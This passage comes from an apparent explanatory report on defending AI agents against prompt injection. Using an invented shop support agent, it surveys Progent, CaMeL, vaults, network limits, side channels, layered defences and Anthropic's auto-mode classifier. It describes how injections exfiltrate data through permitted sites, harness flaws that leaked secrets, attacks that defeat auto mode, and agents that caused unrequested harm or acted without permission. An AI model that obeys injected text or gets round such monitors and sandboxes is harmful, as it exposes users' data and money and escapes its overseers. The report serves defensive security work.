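| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The model did not follow the office-work injections even when it had no defence, so the zeros there lower every average but are not evidence about Progent. Excluding office work, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

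The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey. The result may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The researchers did not test automatically optimised attacks or attacks that used only permitted tools, and they call the result preliminary. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work at LaunchSafe, which builds its own security tools on the same principle.

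*INFUSE* (2026) reports a much less favourable result for versions of Progent and CaMeL adapted to agents that work through a command shell. In tests on five models with 200 combinations of attack and task, neither defence reduced the attack success rate by a distinguishable amount, while a model trained to resist injections did improve security. This is probably because a shell is a single tool that can read, change or send almost anything, so a rule that permits it also permits most attacks. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to these adaptations, but many coding agents work through a shell.

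Open-ended tasks are also difficult. *AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark in which the agent must change its plan according to what it finds. Narisetty and colleagues say it showed that Progent and CaMeL block legitimate work and that suitable policies are hard to assign. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which tests a rival defence, reports that Progent's policies had to be written by hand to run it on AgentDyn's three agents.

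One way to avoid writing policies is to have a second model judge each tool call. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the raw text of emails and web pages away from this model and reports an attack success rate of 0.65%, but it tests only hand-written attacks. The judging model also still sees the arguments of the proposed call, which an attacker may have influenced. This kind of check could be a useful addition, but it isn't a reference monitor, because the decision still depends on a model.

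### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with current models, so they recommend building agents that can do less. In all their design patterns, untrusted text that an agent has read must be unable to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list, if the attacker is the user |
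| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer | Get a false answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools never sees outside text, and a model without tools reads it | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
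| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, which then runs on the outside data | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's message once it has turned it into a query | Influence the query itself |

CaMeL is an example of the fifth pattern, and both CaMeL and FIDES contain the fourth. Some of the patterns don't protect confidentiality by themselves. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that an injection can't add a request in the dual LLM pattern, but private data can still leak through a corrupted answer unless the system also labels its data.

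The pattern determines what the support agent can do for the customer who was charged twice. As an action selector, it could send her a link to her last order, but it couldn't compare her payments. With a program written in advance, it could look up her payments, have ordinary code check for two equal charges on the same order, and refund one of them. The wording of her ticket would not affect that check.

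Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten kinds of agent. A customer service chatbot can use action selection and context minimisation, but they apply only the dual LLM pattern to a coding agent. That fits the *INFUSE* result, since a coding agent's work is hard to specify before it has read the code.

### Keys the model never sees

Unlike a monitor, which controls the actions an agent takes, a vault controls which credentials the agent's software can read. In the vault that Kenney and colleagues describe, the model names a connection, such as "GitHub", and software outside the agent's sandbox adds the key to the request, so the key never enters the model's context. The software adds the key only if the request is going to the address set for that connection.

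Kenney and colleagues, who work for Corvic AI, tested the company's vault with 16 probes. The probes searched the sandbox's environment variables and the usual places for credential files, and tried to reach the cloud provider's internal service for issuing credentials. They also sent requests to sites that repeat back whatever they receive, and to a service unrelated to the connection. None of them found a key. A genuine request to GitHub succeeded, so a lack of network access doesn't explain the result.

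The test also revealed a configuration error. The vault put the key in the wrong part of a request to an economic data service, so the connection failed, but nothing leaked.

The product's own developers ran sixteen probes, which amount to little more than a functional check. The probes didn't test what happens when a permitted site redirects a request elsewhere or when an attacker controls that site. None of them involved an injection, so they show where the key was stored but not how a deceived agent would behave.

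A vault doesn't stop a deceived agent from misusing a connection. If the shop's payments connection can refund any order, the vault will add the key to a fraudulent refund request too. Kenney and colleagues scored the main threats before and after adding a vault by multiplying likelihood and impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The score for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for an over-privileged connection fell only from 20 to 15. These are the developers' own estimates, though it seems right that the score for an over-privileged connection would change little, because storing a key in a vault doesn't limit which records it can change.

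### Limits on traffic, files and tokens

Network restrictions can stop stolen data from leaving. The support agent only needs to reach the payments service, the courier and the mail server, so the shop can block every other address. If an injection then makes the agent put customer data in a URL and request it from an attacker's website, the request fails.

Such a list is only as safe as the services on it. The attacks on GitHub's Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Antigravity all sent data out through permitted sites. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the path, the type of request and the customer account as well as the site's name, and blocking redirects. For example, the shop could let its agent read the courier's tracking pages but not post comments on them.

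A sandbox also holds after the model has been deceived, because the operating system enforces it, but it doesn't check what a permitted program sends. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows outgoing mail, where a prompt-injected agent can send private data in an ordinary-looking email. With labels that record where the data came from, the system can block such an email.

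Some credentials will leak anyway, and a short lifetime limits what a thief can do with them. If the token exposed at Cline had lasted only an hour, it would probably have expired before anyone used it.

An agent can misuse even a short-lived token immediately, so the token's permissions matter too. The shop could issue a token that can refund only the order in the open ticket. An injection could then cost the shop at most the price of that order, whereas a token for the whole payments system would put every order at risk.

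### When the harness fails

All these controls are software and can have bugs of their own. In July 2026, Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reported on tests of coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In these tests, Elad Meged of Novee Security, who builds agents for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), attacked the agents in the vendors' own projects and default configurations.

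Anthropic's harness approved commands that looked safe because they only read information, but a later stage published their output, which let Meged obtain secrets. Anthropic fixed each flaw he reported, but he found others over several rounds, and the last one needed no connection to an attacker's server. Google's agent ran a command without enforcing a restriction that the operator had configured. OpenAI's sandbox protected a list of file locations, but one stage of a job could leave files elsewhere that the next stage trusted.

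None of these was a complete reference monitor by Anderson's requirements. Google's agent could bypass a rule, and OpenAI's let an untrusted stage tamper with what a later stage relied on. Anthropic's pipeline, which runs dozens of checks according to Meged, may have been too complicated for anyone to verify as a whole.

Meged says that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" and that the flaws lay in the harness. He recommends checking data again at the point of use instead of relying on an earlier approval. A command that only reads a file is harmless if its output stays private, but not if the harness posts that output publicly. The article relies mainly on the account of Meged, whose firm sells this kind of testing. However, Google published an advisory with the maximum severity score of 10.0, and Anthropic paid bounties.

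### What a working monitor still lets through

A monitor without bugs can still leak information through a side channel, a signal an attacker can observe even though the system never sends the secret itself. Suppose an agent opens one public page if a customer's balance is over $1,000 and another page on the same site if it isn't. Neither request contains the balance, but whoever runs the site learns whether it is over $1,000. Twenty such choices can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 values, enough to reveal any six-digit code.

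According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working side channels against their own system, one of which used an error that the attacker could trigger. CaMeL's programs are written in a restricted form of Python, in which an error can change what runs next. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends replacing this restricted Python with a language designed for security. Costa and colleagues exclude leaks through the order and timing of tool calls from FIDES's guarantee. Preventing these leaks would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent has read something private.

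Labels can also be wrong from the start. These systems normally trust whatever the user types, so text the user copies from a hostile website gets a trusted label. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. The opposite default would be safer, but each forgotten label would then block legitimate work. A correct label can also become wrong later, for instance when an attacker takes over the account of a colleague whose messages the agent trusts.

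Attacks that use only permitted actions are the hardest to stop. An assistant that is allowed to add meetings to a calendar can add a false one. If the user has to confirm each action, the same lie may deceive the user too. If the shop allows refunds of up to $50 for damaged parcels, a false story about a damaged parcel can satisfy every rule in the policy. The shop can cap its losses by limiting the number of such refunds per day, but the monitor cannot determine whether the parcel was damaged.

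## How do the layers fit together, and what do they cost?

Since no single defence stops every attack, the shop has to combine several and decide what it is willing to pay for each.

A limited version of its support agent might read customers' tickets, look up their accounts and send replies, but not issue refunds. It would still combine strangers' text, private data and a way to send information out, so Meta's Rule of Two would require a person's approval or another reliable check.

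### One agent, seven layers

The shop should start with permissions, because they determine how much damage the other layers have to prevent. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A customer may see only her own account, so the agent should be able to open only that account while it works on her ticket.

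The harness can enforce this whatever the model does. It takes the customer's identity from her login, never from the ticket, and the lookup tool has no field for specifying a different customer. The reply tool has no address field either, because the harness sends every reply to the address on her account. Even if an injection led the model to try to read another customer's orders, the model would have no way to request them.

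The other layers cover what this restriction leaves open.

| Layer | What the shop does | What it protects, and from which failure | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Marks the ticket as untrusted, repeats the rules and leaves out all secrets | Customer data, from crude injections | Data that a better-written injection can reach |
| Model | Uses a model trained to resist injections and a guard model that screens tickets | Customer data, from more skilful injections | Data that an attack can reach if neither model recognises it |
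| Tool permissions | Opens one account per ticket and returns only the fields the task needs | Other customers' records, from a deceived model | The account that is open |
| Credentials | Keeps keys in a vault and issues a token that expires when the ticket closes | Keys, from theft and later reuse | Whatever the token allows while it is valid |
| Outgoing traffic | Blocks other sites and removes links and images from replies | Customer data, from hidden exits | Anything the agent writes in the reply |
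| Human approval | Has an employee read replies that promise money or change an agreement | The shop's money and its customers' trust, from mistakes that no rule describes | Cases in which the employee is deceived or not paying attention |
| Logging | Records what the agent read, requested and sent, where the agent can't edit it | Evidence, from a theft that nobody notices | Everything lost before someone checks |

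Permissions are less reliable if the software checks them only once. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from ASD's ACSC in Australia and cyber security agencies in the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, describes an invented support agent much like this one. Its operator adds a third-party scheduling component and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, uses the old authorisation to reach account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The shop can prevent this by checking permissions on every call and keeping the support agent separate from its other systems.

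The open account can also contain a stranger's text, such as a gift message in the customer's order history. An injection there can't reach anyone else's records, but it could make the agent send the customer a false payment instruction in the shop's name. Removing links from replies doesn't help if the instruction contains a phone number instead of a link.

Memory could carry the same text into later tickets. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, from the security vendor Sophos, recommends logging every write to memory. This agent doesn't need memory, so the shop can start each ticket with an empty context instead.

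Logs are most useful if somebody looks at the failures. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. However, ASD's ACSC warns that agents produce very large, often repetitive logs in which useful signals are hard to find. The logs also contain customers' tickets and account details, so the shop has to protect them too.

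### Why the layers don't simply multiply

An invented calculation shows the attraction of having several layers. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 hostile tickets. The model would obey 2% of them, or 20. Screening misses a fifth of those 20, which leaves 4. The shop has also made an exception to its permissions so that the agent can open the recipient's account when an order was a gift. A quarter of the remaining tickets involve a gift, so one reaches another customer's data:

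1,000 × 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 1.

None of these defences is very strong, yet together they stop 999 of 1,000 attacks. But the calculation is correct only if each rate applies to the tickets that got past the earlier defences. In symbols,

P(theft) = P(model obeys) × P(screening misses, given that the model obeys) × P(permissions allow it, given both).

Developers usually test a defence against a general collection of attacks, so a screen that misses a fifth of all hostile tickets may miss far more of the ones that fool the model, because the same plausible wording can fool both. If it misses three-quarters of those, 15 tickets get through instead of 4, and about 4 of the 15 reach another customer's data.

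A single adaptive attacker can do much more damage. He orders a small gift for each of his victims, tests different wordings until one gets past both the screen and the model, and then sends that wording 1,000 times.

| Who sends the 1,000 tickets | Model obeys | Also pass screening | Also reach another customer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless attackers, with unrelated failures | 20 | 4 | 1 |
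| Attackers whose best wordings fool both model and screen | 20 | 15 | About 4 |
| One attacker who has learned all three weaknesses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The permissions fail only for gifts, but they fail for gifts every time, and the attacker can choose to send one. The 25% in the calculation is therefore not the chance that the permissions will fail on a given attempt. If the shop removes the exception for gifts, the last column becomes zero in every row, however badly the model and the screen perform. Improving the screen would help against careless attackers but might only delay this one.

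### What protection costs

Some defences prevent the agent from finishing legitimate work. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without it. Other defences create work for employees, who have to check false alarms. Suppose the shop receives 100,000 honest tickets a year and an employee spends two minutes on each one that a screen flags. PromptArmor's guard wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean tool results, and Protect AI's detector flagged 28%. If those rates held for tickets, the employee would spend about 19 hours a year on false alarms with the guard and 933 hours with the detector.

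Extra model calls also cost money. Progent needed about 15 times as many calls in the test by Narisetty and colleagues. A check can be much cheaper if it only has to judge a proposed action. Anthropic describes the overhead of auto mode, its automatic approval system for Claude Code, as a small number of tokens per tool call, and has stopped charging subscribers on several plans for it.

The cost of the engineering work is harder to estimate, and the available accounts come from Anthropic, which sells an alternative. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because developers have to configure each new capability. *Running auto mode in production* reports that a manager at Garner Health, which gave Claude Code to all 550 employees, describes maintaining lists of approved commands by hand as tedious. The support agent would need less of this work than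 a coding agent because it has two tools and its tasks rarely change.

### Do people read approval requests?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most detailed evidence that people stop reading approval requests, and explains why the company wants to show fewer.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But many users have also weakened the checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that approve certain shell commands in advance, and most of those users had rules broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

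Anthropic also paid for a controlled experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 testers do coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

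The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. The decline within sessions is harder to explain this way, because the test environment was just as artificial at the start.

People seem to pay more attention when the decision is worth their time. Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans also give people more to disagree about, so not all of that difference is due to attention. Still, the shop would do better to ask an employee about a few unusual replies than about every account lookup. ASD's ACSC adds that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an injection could cause the agent to skip approval.

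### Should a model approve the actions?

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue by having another model make most of these decisions. In auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans on August 14, 2026.

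Anthropic argues that auto mode is at least as safe as what users actually do. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed.

By those figures, the human layer would have added little. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 6 more than the classifier alone. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (13.6%). Some commands were apparently hard for both to recognise, so multiplying their separate failure rates would slightly overstate the protection from combining them.

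Data from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade coding sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Anthropic's strongest claim concerns prompt injection. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even without auto mode or other safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. If that average covers 720 attempts on each of the three models, it amounts to about two successes. The models themselves therefore resisted nearly all the attacks,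 which left auto mode little to improve. The attacks were also optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models in the test.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier itself by inserting synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic then used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. Anthropic warns that these attacks are deliberately difficult and that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

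Willison (2026) responds to Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* in a post of the same name. He accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe and that auto mode is better, but he objects to the remaining 11% of dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He also doubts that any classifier could detect a malicious software package if installing it looks like an ordinary step in the user's task.

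Willison (2026) had raised a more basic objection in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, when Anthropic introduced the feature in March. He distrusts protections that rely on AI because they may decide differently on the same input. He prefers a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict access to files and network connections.

Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he says defeats auto mode 80% of the time. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) reports that auto mode sometimes let a malicious program start and then blocked Claude's attempt to stop it. The 80% is Rehberger's own figure for one attack, but it shows that the zero in the commissioned test doesn't apply to every attack.

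Anthropic compares auto mode with a user who approves almost everything, while Willison compares it with a sandbox. Anthropic has good evidence that auto mode is better than such a user, but its tests don't show that auto mode can replace a sandbox. Anthropic also says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The shop could reasonably let a classifier check routine replies, but it should keep the rule that limits each ticket to one account.

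### What the official guidance recommends

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain after every defence, and to rely mainly on safeguards that don't use a language model. He warns them about products that claim to "stop" it. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks it may not be a good use of an LLM.

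The NCSC published more practical advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models acted without permission. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it recommends blocking network connections by default, giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, and making sure someone can halt it immediately. DIGIT reports that for higher-risk uses the NCSC suggests extra protections, including classifiers, which are themselves models, alongside deterministic checks. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

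The guidance that the NCSC co-wrote is stricter and says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this might rule out the support agent, which accesses customers' accounts. But the same document discusses high-impact actions that need human approval, so it evidently allows for some organisations going further. A cautious shop could start with an agent that drafts replies from public information, and connect the accounts only after testing the restrictions.

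The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, NIST (2026) asked the public for ways to constrain and monitor what agents can access, as input to future voluntary guidelines. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Respondents also wanted government guidance on implementation. NIST's proposed "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses, include ones for single-agent and multi-agent systems.

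OWASP's lists help a company work out what could go wrong. ASD's ACSC recommends OWASP's material for this purpose, but cautions that the 2025 list concentrates on weaknesses of language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. OWASP has since published a separate top ten for agentic applications. To decide which accounts its agent may open, the shop can use the NCSC's rule about dropping privileges, since a ranking of risks doesn't settle that question.

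### Who is responsible for what?

In a May 2026 post reprinted by New Business, the NCSC says people are accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, the access they gave it, the safeguards around it and the consequences. Before connecting an agent to real data, an organisation should know who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. Most of these duties fall on the deployer, here the shop.

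The joint guidance spreads the work more widely, addressing its advice on design mainly to developers, on development to developers and vendors, and on deployment and operation to vendors and operators. Vendors therefore share responsibility even after the sale, including for safe default settings. This weakens ServiceNow's defence of the default settings that let its agents recruit each other.

The guidance doesn't treat the company that trains the underlying model as a separate group, but the shop can't retrain the model and has no practical way to measure how it responds to thousands of adaptive attacks. The model maker can do both, and can publish attack success rates for repeated attempts as well as single ones. The vendor of the harness or a tool can make sure the software checks permissions on every call, and can warn customers when it finds a flaw. The vendors in Comment and Control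 failed to publish such a warning.

Only the shop knows that a gift exception exists and that its order histories contain messages from strangers. It also decides whether to connect the accounts. A small shop may have no security staff, which is a good reason for vendors to ship restrictive defaults. It can still name an employee who has the authority to switch the agent off and knows how to do it, even outside business hours.
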